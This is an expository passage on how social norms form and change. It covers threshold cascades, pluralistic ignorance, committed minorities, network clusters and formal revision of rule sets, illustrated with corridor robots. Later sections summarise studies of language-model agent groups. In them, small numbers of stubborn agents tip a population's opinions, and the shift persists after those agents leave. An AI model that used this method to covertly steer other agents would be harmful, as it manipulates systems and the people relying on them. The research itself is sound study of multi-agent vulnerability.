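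A second model helps to explain why change can be abrupt when it does come. De, Nau and colleagues (2018), in *Tipping Points for Norm Change in Human Cultures*, gave each norm a score that combines its payoff, with weight 1 − *m*, and a conformity score, with weight *m*. In the sharpest version, the conformity score is 1 for the majority's norm and 0 for the minority's. If *d* is the new norm's advantage in payoff, its lead in total score is (1 − m)d − m while it is in the minority and (1 − m)d + m once it is in the majority. Norms with a higher score spread in proportion to that lead. With *d* at 0.7, a value from the paper, the leads for two illustrative societies are:

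| | Loose society (*m* = 0.1) | Tight society (*m* = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| **New norm in the minority** | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| **New norm in the majority** | 0.73 | 0.82 |

At the halfway point, the pressure to change becomes about 1.4 times as strong in the loose society and 41 times as strong in the tight one, because conformity now favors the new norm instead of the old one. If *m* were above 0.41, the new norm could never spread from a minority. The jump also depends on the sharp boundary. When conformity scores rise gradually with a norm's popularity, neither society tips, and the looser one changes faster.

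### Norms that most members privately reject

The robots in the corridor know what the others do, but people often have to guess what others think as well, and they can guess wrong. Bicchieri's conditions for following a social norm include what a person expects others to do and what they believe others think people ought to do, but not the person's own opinion of the rule. A norm can therefore persist even if almost everyone dislikes it, as long as each person believes the others support it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

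The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of a survey in which all the landlords said they would rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* found the same kind of error in all 55 countries it covered. People underestimated their compatriots' willingness to give money to fight climate change by 28 per cent on average, with national averages ranging from 11 per cent in the United Kingdom to 43 per cent in Bosnia and Herzegovina.

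Such errors can sustain themselves, because people see others comply with a norm but usually can't see their reluctance. Suppose everyone in an office stays late but would rather leave at five. Leaving together would be worth 4 to each and staying together is worth 1, so each would leave if more than a fifth of the others did. Nobody has ever seen a colleague leave at five, so each concludes that the others are content to stay, and stays too, which gives the others the same misleading evidence.

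The error can also arise from the order in which people act. Neill, in *Cascade Effects in Heterogeneous Populations*, models agents that choose in turn, gain from following an established norm, and infer others' preferences from their earlier choices. Most agents can end up choosing an action they dislike because they wrongly believe that the majority prefers it. As a simple illustration, suppose that 60 per cent of agents prefer to leave at five. Each acts on its own preference until one option leads by two choices, after which everyone chooses that option. The chance that the option the minority prefers wins is 0.4²/(0.4² + 0.6²), or about 31 per cent.

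Correcting the error might not end the norm. If staying late is an equilibrium, a worker who learns that everyone hates it still loses by being the only one to leave on time. In *‘Everybody’s doing it’*, Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy (2025) tested this explanation against the view that bad norms depend on uncertainty about what others want. They varied people's information about one another's preferences in an experiment and found clear support for the uncertainty view.

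The switching inequality is consistent with that result if *q* is a forecast. Someone who learns that colleagues also want to leave at five may predict that at least a fifth of them will, and so leave too. A simple learning robot estimates *q* from past meetings and has no beliefs about other robots' preferences. It therefore can't misjudge those preferences, and announcing them would not change its behaviour, because it can't use them to predict what other robots will do.

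Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, model how people misjudge each other's opinions in tight and loose cultures. They propose an explanation for why people underestimate support for causes such as women's rights and why some societies change faster than others. For loose cultures, they suggest accurate information as a remedy. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* reports weak evidence of the same pattern. A message about pluralistic ignorance was followed by slightly stronger belief in climate change in loose cultures and had no detectable effect in tight ones, but the difference was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. The study did not find that people in tighter nations conform more to messages about norms, which is a reason not to read models of tight societies as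 descriptions of particular countries.

### A cascade among ten agents

So far every agent has had the same threshold. When thresholds vary, small differences between individuals can decide the outcome. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made this point in 1978 with an example similar to the one below.

Ten agents follow an old norm, and each has a threshold, the number of others that must switch to a new norm before it will. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The agent with threshold 0 switches unprompted. The agent with threshold 1 then switches, followed by the agent with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have switched.

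If one agent's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first agent still switches, but every other agent needs to see at least two others switch. The process therefore stops with one follower of the new norm and nine of the old. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, so a survey would find almost identical attitudes in the two societies, even though only the original one abandons the old norm.

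The position of the gap matters more than its size. Raising the threshold of 5 to 6 instead would stop the cascade after five agents, and raising the 9 to 10 would stop it after nine. A single accident may also be enough to restart a stalled society. If the most reluctant agent, with threshold 9, tried the new behaviour by mistake, two agents would be using it. That would meet the threshold of the pair at 2, and the rest would follow. By the time the reluctant agent reconsidered, all nine others would have switched, meeting its threshold too.

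These thresholds can come from the switching inequality. If an agent has nine others to meet and needs to see one of them switch, it values the new norm about eight times as much as the old. An agent that needs to see two switch values it about three and a half times as much. So the cascade fails because one agent, which still strongly prefers the new norm, values it less than it might have.

The agent with threshold 0 is harder to explain. If agents earn a payoff only when they match others, no finite value of *b* would make it switch first. It may be experimenting, wrongly expect others to switch, or have less need to coordinate, as agents do in De and colleagues' model when *c* is low.

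This picture fits the record of human norms better than the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory, which held that people absorb norms through long socialisation until following them becomes a need. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his theory implies that norms change slowly and only through intensive interaction. But new norms can form quickly among strangers, and old ones often end abruptly. Smoking in public without asking permission, for instance, went from normal to unacceptable. Still, a norm doesn't end just because it is wasteful. Corruption can persist even when it brings a society to the brink of collapse.

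### Following a norm without calculating

Every agent in the cascade compares options, but people follow many norms without considering alternatives. *Norm internalization in artificial societies* (Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte, 2010) repeats an example from the modeller Joshua Epstein, who went upstairs to dress one morning and never considered being a nudist for the day. An agent has internalised a norm when it follows the norm for its own sake, regardless of rewards or punishments from others.

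Andrighetto and colleagues added this ability to EMIL-A, the norm-recognising agent described earlier. At first, the agent calculates whether to comply, and does so if it estimates the chance of punishment for a violation at above 30 per cent. Meanwhile it tracks the norm's salience, a measure of how important and active the norm seems. Salience rises when the agent complies, sees others comply, or sees someone punish a violation and explain why. It falls when violations go unpunished. Once salience is high enough and the agent has repeated its calculation a set number of times, it stops calculating and complies automatically. It keeps tracking salience, though, and starts calculating again if the norm seems to be dying out.

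The simulations used 100 agents that met in pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma, in which the norm was to cooperate. Any agent could give up 1 unit of its own payoff to take 4 from a partner that had defected. Ten agents held the norm from the start and taught it to others. The other 90 were a mix, in varying proportions, of agents that could internalise the norm and strategic agents, which had no representation of norms and repeated whichever action had earned them the most.

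The agents took about 600 steps to internalise the norm. In one set of runs, punishment became impossible at that point. Cooperation stayed stable if many agents had internalised the norm. When few had, the strategic agents learned that defecting was now to their advantage, the norm's salience fell, and the internalisers went back to calculating whether to cooperate. Since they could no longer be punished, they had little reason to continue.

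The number of strategic agents probably mattered so much because of how Andrighetto and colleagues weighted each kind of evidence. One unpunished defector lowers salience by as much as two cooperators raise it. Leaving aside the agent's own conduct, salience therefore falls only when more than about a third of the others defect without punishment. A society with 70 strategic agents reaches that point when half of them defect, while one with 20 can't reach it even if they all do.

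Societies with more internalisers also needed fewer punishments. But a society made up entirely of internalisers would have trouble noticing that a norm no longer served a purpose. Each member would see the others complying, which would keep the norm salient and so keep everyone complying. Andrighetto and colleagues conclude that some strategic or calculating agents are necessary to break this cycle.

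The same routine delays change when goals shift. Suppose that most of the corridor robots have internalised "keep left" before the new doors raise *b* to 4. Robots that still calculate will switch if more than a fifth of the fleet keeps right. If over 80 per cent have internalised the old side, the calculating robots can't reach that share even by switching together, so the whole fleet keeps left. If 60 per cent have internalised it, the other 40 per cent can switch and will gain by staying switched, which leaves the fleet split 60 to 40. Two robots that meet then match only 52 per cent of the time.

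The delay is useful when the disturbance is temporary. If enforcement breaks down for a day, a society of internalisers keeps a norm that calculating agents would have dropped. Whether the delay helps or harms depends on the value of the old norm, which the agents in this simulation do not assess. The designers also decided when an agent would stop calculating, so the simulation tests the effects of internalisation but provides little evidence about its causes. *Conditions and Effects of Norm Internalization* (Batzke and Ernst, 2023) describes a later simulation in which agents could internalise more than one norm and either approve or disapprove of each. Playing with cooperative partners generally made internalisation easier, and internalisation in turn encouraged compliance.

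### When a norm loses its purpose

A norm can also become unnecessary without a better one to replace it. Suppose the builders widen the corridor so that robots can pass on either side. Neither keeping left nor keeping right achieves anything now. In De and colleagues' terms, *c* has fallen to 0 and the two sides are equally good, so a robot has no reason to keep or change its habit.

A norm that has lost its purpose fades gradually. If every robot has a 1 per cent chance in each round of resetting its habit by coin toss, the share that keeps left drops below 90 per cent after 23 rounds and below 60 per cent after 161. By the standard most simulations use, the norm is already gone when the share drops below 90 per cent. There is no tipping point, because one robot's change of habit gives the others no reason to follow. A slow decline therefore suggests that a norm has lost its purpose, whereas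 a long delay followed by a sudden collapse suggests that a rival norm has replaced it.

Enforcement can sustain a norm after it stops being useful. In the corridor too narrow for passing, an empty robot loses 1 by backing out and saves a loaded robot 3. If new loaded robots can reverse as easily as empty ones, the saving might fall to 1, and the fleet would gain nothing from the rule. But if the average penalty for breaking it is above 1, empty robots will keep backing out for as long as the punishment lasts.

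Internalised norms may outlast both the purpose and the penalties, since internalisers respond to neither until salience falls.

### Agents that don't fit the inequality

Some agents would act the same way whatever others did. A person who refuses to pay bribes on principle doesn't estimate how many others refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Parsons's theory may describe moral norms like this, which people have internalised as unconditional demands, even though it fails as a theory of social norms in general. For such a person *q* is irrelevant, and so are *a* and *b* unless they include the value of a clear conscience. Including that value would make the inequality fit, but the inequality would then assume the conviction it was supposed to explain.

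A threshold cascade can still include people with convictions. Those who favour the new behaviour have a threshold of 0, and those who favour the old one never switch. They matter most when they start a cascade that otherwise wouldn't begin, or when their refusal to switch keeps it from reaching people with higher thresholds. The number of such people has to be established empirically, and what people say is a poor guide to it. Studies reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy often found that people's stated beliefs didn't match their conduct. In one, whether people discriminated depended mainly on what they thought society expected of them, and less on their own view of what was right. A model of how norm internalisation evolved, summarised by the US mathematical biology institute NIMBioS, predicts that under some conditions a small number of "over-socialized" people will make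 extreme sacrifices for their group.

Other agents respond to *q* but ignore the payoffs. Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021) model conformist internalisers, which follow the majority of their group even when doing so harms them, so their threshold is always one half. Raising the value of the new behaviour from 1 to 4 would lower a payoff-maximising agent's threshold to one fifth but would not change theirs. Odouard and colleagues found that a minority of these agents can stabilise high levels of cooperation, even though about half of all actions in the model go unobserved and therefore unpunished. Because they ignore payoffs, these agents would also protect a harmful norm once most of the group followed it.

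The inequality also covers only the next meeting, and an agent that plans further ahead might accept a loss now to persuade others to switch. Suppose that a robot expects 100 more meetings, with *a* at 1 and *b* at 4. If it stays on the left, it earns 100. If it switches and the others take *T* meetings to follow, it earns 4 × (100 − *T*), which is more than 100 whenever *T* is below 75. Going first is worthwhile even though *q* is 0, provided the robot's example persuades the others. In a large fleet, each robot has so little influence that it may prefer to let another take the loss.

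Language-model agents can behave in ways the inequality doesn't predict, even without any such plan. In the naming game described earlier, both letters earned the same reward, so the threshold was one half, yet groups of Llama 3.1 agents that all began on Q moved to M without any committed agents. Treating the model's bias towards M as a larger *b* doesn't explain the move, because *q* was 0 at the start. Some agents must have chosen M when nothing in their experience favoured it. Predicting when such a group will drop a norm would therefore require measuring how the model responds to particular histories, because predictions based on the payoffs in its instructions would be wrong.

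## How meeting patterns, group size and committed minorities change norms

A norm can change because agents start to meet different partners, even when no ordinary agent's goals change. Suppose 100 robots keep left in a building where both sides of the corridor work equally well. Each robot uses the side that most of the last five robots it met used. The manager then replaces ten of them with robots that always keep right. If all 100 meet at random, about a tenth of the robots that an old robot meets keep right. The chance that at least three of the last five did is 0.9 per cent, so the old robots hardly ever switch.

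Now suppose the ten new robots all work on one floor with only ten old ones. An old robot meets a right-keeper 53 per cent of the time, and the chance that most of its last five partners kept right is 55 per cent. Each old robot that switches adds to the share of right-keepers, and soon the whole floor keeps right. In the switching inequality, *a* and *b* stay the same, but *q* changes, because it is the share of right-keepers among the robots that an old robot meets.

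### Deriving a critical mass

The ten new robots are a committed minority. The critical mass is the smallest committed minority that makes the whole society switch. A short calculation gives its size for agents that follow the majority behavior in their last five meetings.

Let *p* be the committed share of the society and *s* the share of all agents now using the new behaviour. Each of an ordinary agent's five partners used it with probability *s*. The chance that three, four or five of them did is

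10s³(1 − s)² + 5s⁴(1 − s) + s⁵ = 10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵

The committed agents always use the new behaviour, and the remaining 1 − *p* use it with this probability. In the next round, the share is therefore

s′ = p + (1 − p)(10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵)

At the start only the committed agents use the new behaviour, so *s* equals *p*. Repeating the calculation gives these results:

| Committed share | What happens |
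|---|---|
| 10% | The new behaviour levels off at 11% |
| 16% | It levels off at 23% |
| 17% | It passes half in round 28 and 99% in round 32 |
| 20% | It passes half in round 8 and 99% in round 11 |

The share stops rising when s′ equals *s*. If *F* is the majority probability, this happens when p = (s − F)/(1 − F). For values of *s* below 1, the right-hand side has a maximum of about 0.165, when *s* is about 0.275. If *p* is larger than this maximum, the share cannot settle short of full adoption, so the society tips once *p* passes about 16.5 per cent.

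With a memory of three meetings, *F* is 3s² − 2s³ and the tipping point is exactly one ninth, or about 11 per cent. If agents just copy their last partner, there is no threshold, and a committed group of any size eventually wins. As memory grows, the threshold rises towards one half, because a longer record is less likely to contain a misleading majority.

The calculation assumes random mixing, so it doesn't apply to the robots gathered on one floor. It also assumes a population large enough for chance to average out. In a group of 24, chance can push the new behaviour over the threshold or keep it below. The calculation also assumes that agents have five new meetings before each choice. If they replaced only the oldest memory each time, the switch would take longer but the tipping point would be the same, because a steady mix of partners fills the memory in the same proportions either way.

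A change in goals can still make it easier for a minority to change the norm. If keeping right became worth twice as much as keeping left, two right-keepers in five would be enough to make a robot keep right, and the critical mass would fall from 16.5 per cent to about 3 per cent.

### The naming game and an experiment with people

The best-known theoretical estimate of the critical mass is lower, at about 9.8 per cent. It comes from an exact formula in Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011). *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* studies the naming game with two words, A and B, where everyone starts with B except a committed share that always says A. Under the game's rules for adding and deleting words, an agent can switch to A after hearing it twice in a row. An agent with a memory of five, by comparison, needs three meetings with the new behaviour.

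How long a society takes to switch norms depends strongly on the size of the committed minority. If the minority is above the threshold, the time to full agreement grows with the logarithm of the population, so large societies switch almost as quickly as small ones. If it is below the threshold, a finite society still switches eventually by chance, but the expected wait grows exponentially with the population, so a large society effectively never switches.

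In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether people tip in the same way. They recruited 194 participants online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired people at random and showed each pair a photograph of a face. Each person typed a name for the face, gained 10 cents if the two names matched or lost 10 cents if they didn't, and then saw what their partner had typed. Participants didn't know how large their group was and earned nothing for agreement across it.

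Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers began typing a different one and kept typing it. Confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the members in five groups, and 25 per cent or more in five others. All five smaller minorities failed, including the largest, at 21 per cent. By the end, an average of only 6 per cent of ordinary participants in those groups were using the new name. All five larger minorities won over more than half of the ordinary participants, and those between 25 and 27 per cent won over 72 to 100 per cent. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

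Centola and colleagues had predicted a threshold of about 25 per cent from a model in which people use the name they have heard most often in their last 12 interactions. They based the number 12 on participants' behaviour in earlier experiments. Extending the five-meeting calculation to 12 meetings supports their prediction. If agents break ties by tossing a coin, the majority of 12 meetings gives the same result as the majority of 11, and the threshold is 24.2 per cent, which matches their simulations of large populations.

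The experiment is good evidence that tipping points exist among people, but with ten groups and a limited number of rounds, it locates this one only between 21 and 25 per cent. Centola and colleagues say they don't expect 25 per cent to be universal. Their participants had no attachment to the name they had settled on, whereas people are often attached to an established norm.

### Why reported thresholds vary so widely

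Much of the variation comes from how agents learn:

| Learning rule | Critical mass |
|---|---|
| Naming game, only the hearer updates | About 7% |
| Naming game, both players update | About 10% |
| Majority of the last 3 meetings | 11% |
| Majority of the last 5 meetings | 16.5% |
| Most common name in the last 12 meetings | 24.2% |
| Most common name in the last 100 meetings | 40% |

The first figure comes from *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015), which changed the naming game only by letting hearers alone update. When both players update, an undecided agent that says the old word, B, to a holder of B drops the new word, A, from its own list. When only hearers update, saying B no longer has this effect, so a smaller minority succeeds. The last two figures come from simulations in Centola, Becker and colleagues' *Supplementary Materials for Experimental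 evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). In the same simulations, the critical mass is below 10 per cent if agents value the new option twice as much as the old.

*The Emergence of Consensus*, a review by Baronchelli (2017), reports thresholds from 10 to 40 per cent for naming games in which agents differ in how committed they are. Flint Ashery and colleagues measured thresholds from zero to 67 per cent among language models.

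Researchers also use different standards for success. Xie and colleagues wait for everyone to switch, whereas Centola and colleagues required more than half of the ordinary participants to do so. The result also depends on how long a study runs. In the five-meeting calculation, a committed minority of 17 per cent has brought the new behaviour to only 33 per cent after 20 rounds, so an experimenter who stopped there would record a failure.

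### Movement, memory and networks

In most of these models, any agent can meet any other. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, gave each agent a fixed set of neighbours. They arranged some societies on a square grid and others on a small-world network, a ring of agents linked to their nearest neighbours, with a tenth of the links redirected at random to create shortcuts.

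Ordinary agents do not move on their own. At each step, an agent adopts the behaviour that has been more common in its neighbourhood, counting the current step and those it remembers. In a tie, it keeps its current behaviour. The committed agents start out evenly spread and never change their behaviour, but each may swap places with a neighbouring ordinary agent. Shymanski and colleagues varied the chance of moving, the length of memory, the number of agents, the type of network and the number of steps. They ran each of the 432 resulting combinations with 50 different minority sizes. They counted a society as tipped when half of all its agents, including the committed ones, used the new behaviour.

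Movement had the largest effect. With a memory of five steps and a limit of 200 steps, stationary committed minorities had to make up 28 to 40 per cent of the population to change the norm, depending on the network. If committed agents moved in a tenth of the steps, they needed 12 to 18 per cent. The paper's discussion describes a tenfold fall from "roughly 25%", but these figures show a fall of about a half to two-thirds.

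A model of agents without memory on a grid shows why movement helps committed agents spread a new behaviour. Each ordinary agent has four neighbours and switches to the new behaviour only if at least three of them use it. If the committed agents are evenly spread and can't move, few ordinary agents have three of them as neighbours. If the committed agents can move, they sometimes gather around an ordinary agent by chance and convert it. Many converts revert when the committed agents move on, but a two-by-two block of converts can survive without them. Each convert in the block has two neighbours using the new behaviour and two using the old one, and an agent doesn't switch when its neighbours are tied.

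More time also made tipping easier. In many combinations the minority always won eventually, however small it was, and the number of agents hardly mattered. In the naming game, by contrast, a small minority's expected wait grows exponentially with the population. This difference probably arises because a mobile minority has to win over only one neighbourhood at a time, and neighbourhoods are no bigger in a larger society. Nothing in the model pushes agents back toward the old norm either, since ordinary agents never make mistakes and no committed agents defend it.

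Longer memory made the old norm more resistant, although each extra step of memory had less effect than the one before. Longer memory could also offset the advantage that committed agents gained from having more time. When they moved in half of the steps, the threshold was about the same after 200 steps in a society without memory as after 5,000 steps in one with a memory of ten.

Agents with more neighbours were harder to convert when the minority could move, because each committed agent was a smaller part of what they saw. But once a minority was large enough to win, extra links usually helped the new behaviour spread faster, and slowed it only when committed agents were scarce and memories were long. In a formula that Shymanski and colleagues fitted to more than 350,000 runs, doubling the committed share cuts the time to full adoption to about a third.

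Only the committed agents moved in these simulations. If ordinary agents moved too, they could carry the new behaviour to other neighbourhoods, but they could also carry the old one back. Shymanski and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Separate clusters keep rival norms alive

Groups that seldom meet can keep different norms indefinitely. Suppose two floors have equal numbers of robots, one floor keeps left and the other keeps right, and each robot follows the majority of its last five partners. If a tenth of each robot's meetings are with the other floor, then by the five-meeting calculation about 99 per cent of robots on each floor still follow their own floor's norm. Nearly all meetings between floors end in a jam, but they are usually too rare to change a robot's majority. The two norms can coexist if fewer than about 18 per cent of meetings are between floors. Above that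 level, any small imbalance grows until one norm takes over both floors.

Lu, Korniss and Szymanski (2010), in *The Naming Game in Social Networks*, found the same effect in a real pattern of friendships. They ran the naming game on a network of 1,127 American school pupils with an average of about nine friends each. Everyone agreed on one word in only 10 per cent of the 10,000 runs, while two words survived in 35 per cent and three in 55 per cent. Players always reached agreement in an artificial network that had the same number of members, average number of friends and level of friends in common, but no separate communities.

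The surviving words followed the social divisions in the school data. In one run, black and white pupils in the high school and the middle school formed four groups, each of which kept its own word for a long time. The two middle-school groups then came to share one word, apparently because more friendships crossed racial lines there. The simulated pupils had no attachment to their group or its word, so their disagreement came only from who talked to whom.

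In the most extreme case, every member of a group is linked to every other member, and a single link joins each group to the next. *Non-equilibrium dynamics of language games on complex networks* reports that the number of surviving words then equals the number of groups. More links between groups remove this obstacle to agreement. *Local communities obstruct global consensus* (2016) reports that once these links are dense enough, neither the number nor the size of the groups affects how agreement develops.

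Baronchelli describes similar behaviour in people, in a face-naming experiment with groups of up to 96. Those who could meet anyone in their group agreed on a single name, while those who met only their neighbours in a spatial network formed clusters with different names. A single threshold for a whole society can therefore be misleading. A minority too small to change the whole society's norm may already have changed the norm in one cluster, and a norm that most clusters have adopted may never reach the last one.

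### How group size fixes the outcome

The ordinary agents in these models treat both behaviours alike unless the designer gives one a higher value. Language models often favour one behaviour without being told to, as the groups that drifted from Q to M showed, and the number of agents affects how much this preference matters. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, by Flint, Aiello, Pastor-Satorras and Baronchelli, measured the effect of group size in the naming game with four models: Alibaba's QwQ-32B, Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1. The agents chose between two words, and the researchers used eleven pairs with a social meaning, such as "man" and "woman".

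Running a language model for every choice in a very large group would have been too expensive. But an agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five meetings can have only 1,365 different histories. Flint and colleagues extracted the probability that each model would choose each word after each history. They then simulated agents that chose words using these probabilities, and checked that the results closely matched those of groups running the actual models. This let them simulate groups of up to a million agents, according to Quadir's summary of the research for City St George's.

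In groups of 24 agents, interaction strengthened some individual preferences, reversed others and created new ones. For example, individual Llama agents slightly favoured "Mexican" over "American", and groups of them chose it far more often. The result depended on the model as well as the words. Individual agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but groups of QwQ and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

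For every model and word pair, the word a group settled on became more predictable as groups grew. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", they settled on "African" in 60 per cent of the runs that reached agreement with three agents, 72 per cent with ten, 98 per cent with 100 and effectively all with 1,000. The group size beyond which the outcome stopped varying ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000 simulated agents, for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White". Group size could also change which word was favoured. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay".

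Small groups are unpredictable because a few early choices can decide the outcome. In large groups, such accidents cancel out and even a slight systematic tendency prevails. As a simple illustration, if each agent independently chooses a particular word with a probability of 55 per cent, that word has a majority 63 per cent of the time among 11 agents and more than 99.9 per cent of the time among 1,001.

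Flint and colleagues also worked out what would happen in an infinitely large group, where chance plays no part. For most combinations of model and words, they found one of two situations. In some, agreement on the losing word is unstable, so a few deviations are enough to start a move away from it. This may be why Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. In others, agreement on either word is stable, but a group whose agents start with empty memories moves towards the favoured one. Exceptions included large groups of Llama agents, which often failed to agree on "old" or "young", or on "less" or "more", and a few small groups of QwQ agents, which never settled between "husband" and "wife".

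Adding agents can therefore change what a system settles on even if the model, instructions and rewards stay the same. Baronchelli, quoted by Quadir, recommends testing a range of group sizes, since behaviour seen at one size may not appear at another. The sizes that matter in practice may differ from those in the study, because all the agents in a group ran the same model and any two could meet. When the agents also gave short reasons for their choices, larger groups were again more predictable, but the researchers could test this version only on a smaller range of sizes. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses the same kind of stored probabilities to study groups whose agents meet along the links of a network.

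### Shifts that outlast their cause

Agents in the naming game start with no history, but a deployed group may already lean one way. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) focus on a group's starting point in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, which reports the experiments with 100 pairs of opinions that Dolan described. They tested nine models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. They used the same procedure as in De Marzo's earlier work with meaningless labels, so agents again had no memory.

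Opinions differ from meaningless labels because a model may prefer one of them. The researchers therefore added a term, *h*, to the earlier curve for the probability of choosing the first opinion:

P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

As before, *m* is the first opinion's lead and β is the strength of the pull towards the majority. The new term, *h*, acts like an addition to that lead. If *h* is 0.2, agents respond to an even split as if the first opinion were ahead by 20 percentage points.

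Suppose that β is 2 and *h* is 0.2. When the group is evenly split, an agent chooses the first opinion 69 per cent of the time, so a group that starts from a tie will move towards it. But if 95 per cent of the group starts with the second opinion, an agent chooses the first only about 6 per cent of the time. The group then settles with about 94 per cent of agents supporting the second opinion, even though they would usually choose the first if the group were evenly split.

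A group can be trapped in this way only if β is above 1 and the preference is weak enough. At a β of 2, *h* must be below about 0.27, and at a β of 3, below about 0.43. More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs met this condition for the larger Gemma 3 model, about 60 per cent for Gemini and 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues tested the prediction on 20 pairs for each model, starting groups with 95 per cent of agents holding the less preferred opinion. The groups predicted to be trapped kept that opinion, and the others switched to the preferred one.

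To find the tipping points, the researchers added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion. In one test, 35 of them joined 50 ordinary Gemma agents that favoured "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". The ordinary agents switched to favouring "biological sex classification" and kept that opinion after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, where the model's preference was stronger, even 225 stubborn agents produced only a temporary shift. For some pairs of opinions, fewer than one stubborn agent for every ten ordinary ones was enough to tip the group. This ratio counts stubborn agents against ordinary ones, so it isn't directly comparable with thresholds given as a share of the whole society. For example, the 35 stubborn agents equalled 70 per cent of the number of ordinary agents but made up 41 per cent of the combined group.

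Removing the stubborn agents doesn't undo the shift, because each ordinary agent reads a list on which nearly everyone supports the new opinion, and follows that majority. Its choice keeps the list the same for the next agent, so no agent needs to remember the stubborn ones. The researchers showed that the shift persists by gradually changing how many stubborn agents there were and which side they took, then reversing the process. With the same stubborn agents present, a group could hold either opinion, depending on which one it had held before.

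The corridor robots would behave the same way. Once the whole fleet keeps right, every robot's last five partners have kept right, so removing the committed robots would not change the norm. Because keeping left and keeping right work equally well, restoring the old norm would take a new committed minority of about 16.5 per cent that keeps left.

Reversal can be easier when the agents prefer the original state. With a β of 2 and an *h* of 0.2, De Marzo and colleagues' equations imply that stubborn supporters of the preferred opinion could free a trapped group if there were about 4 of them for every 100 ordinary agents. An operator who discovers that outsiders have manipulated a group must therefore exclude them and also either reset the ordinary agents' opinions or add enough dissent to push the group back.

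Such traps may become more common as models become more capable. Larger models generally followed the majority more closely than smaller ones from the same family. In tests of three models with groups of 20 to 500, the pull of the majority stayed the same or grew slightly with group size, while preferences tended to weaken. De Marzo's 2024 study found that the majority's pull usually fell as groups grew, but it used older models, which may have been worse at reading long lists.

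The percentages of vulnerable opinions are less certain than the mechanism. Agents followed the same type of curve under five wordings of the prompt, but whether a particular pair was vulnerable could depend on the wording. The agents also saw only opinions, without arguments or evidence that might have changed their minds.

Both studies of language models call their results "collective misalignment", but they measure departures from the models' own initial preferences, not from human values. If those preferences are mistaken, a group that abandons them may end up closer to what people want.

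## How explicit norms are rewritten while a system runs

Changing a norm that exists only in agents' behavior requires getting enough of them to act differently. If "keep left" is instead a line in the rule file for a building, the building's manager can replace it with a single edit. The new rule may conflict with others in the file, though, and even if it doesn't, the building may not run any better.

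### Adding, removing and revising rules

The standard theory of such edits comes from belief revision, the study of how a reasoner should change a set of beliefs. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set it out in 1985, and researchers call it AGM after their initials. Alchourrón and Makinson had come to the subject by asking what happens when a legislator removes a regulation from a legal code.

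The theory has three operations. Expansion adds an item without checking it against the rest. Contraction removes an item and as little else as possible. Revision adds an item and keeps the set consistent, if necessary by first removing whatever conflicts with it. Suppose the file contains "keep left in corridors" and the manager wants to add "keep right in corridors". Expansion would leave both rules in the file, giving the robots contradictory orders. Revision would remove the old rule before adding the new one.

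Contraction is harder than deleting a line. Suppose the file contains these three rules:

1. Loaded robots must keep left.
2. Loaded robots must use the cargo lane.
3. Robots in the cargo lane must keep left.

If the manager deletes the first rule, loaded robots must still keep left, because the other two rules imply it. To remove this requirement, the manager must also delete the second or the third rule. Logic doesn't determine which one, so the choice depends on whether the manager cares more about the cargo lane or about the side on which robots drive in it.

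AGM also lists postulates, conditions that any sensible operation should meet. One of them, recovery, requires that if you remove something and then put it back, you have everything you started with. In 2009 Guido Boella, Gabriella Pigozzi and Leendert van der Torre examined whether the postulates carry over to norms. AGM represents each belief as a single proposition, but a norm has a condition and a requirement, so they represented each norm as a pair. They showed that some postulates cannot be expressed for such pairs, and that others are consistent with only some logics of norms.

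Depending on the logic used, restoring a withdrawn norm may not bring back the original rules. Suppose a rule file contains only the rule that robots in a corridor must keep left, which implies that loaded robots in a corridor must keep left. The manager withdraws that consequence, so the rule now covers only unloaded robots, and later restores it. The file then has one rule for loaded robots and one for unloaded robots. If the logic allows reasoning by cases, the two rules together are equivalent to the original, since every robot is either loaded or unloaded. If it doesn't, each rule applies only to a robot known to meet its condition, so a robot with a broken load sensor has no instruction, even though the manager restored exactly what was withdrawn.

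### Repeal and annulment

Removing a rule can also undo its past effects, depending on how it is removed. Suppose the owner of a driverless taxi pays a fine of 60 in March because the taxi used a restricted street, and the council removes the restriction in June. If the council repeals the rule, it stops applying from June onwards and the fine stands. If the council annuls the rule, it counts as never having been valid, and the owner can claim the 60 back. Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo modelled the two kinds of removal, which they call abrogation and annulment, in a formal logic in 2010.

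A system that handles annulment must record both the period each rule covers and when each version of the record was made. If a restriction that covered March is annulled between April and July, the correct answer to "Did the restriction apply in March?" changes from yes in April to no in July. A manager who overwrites the rule file loses the information needed to work out who is owed a refund.

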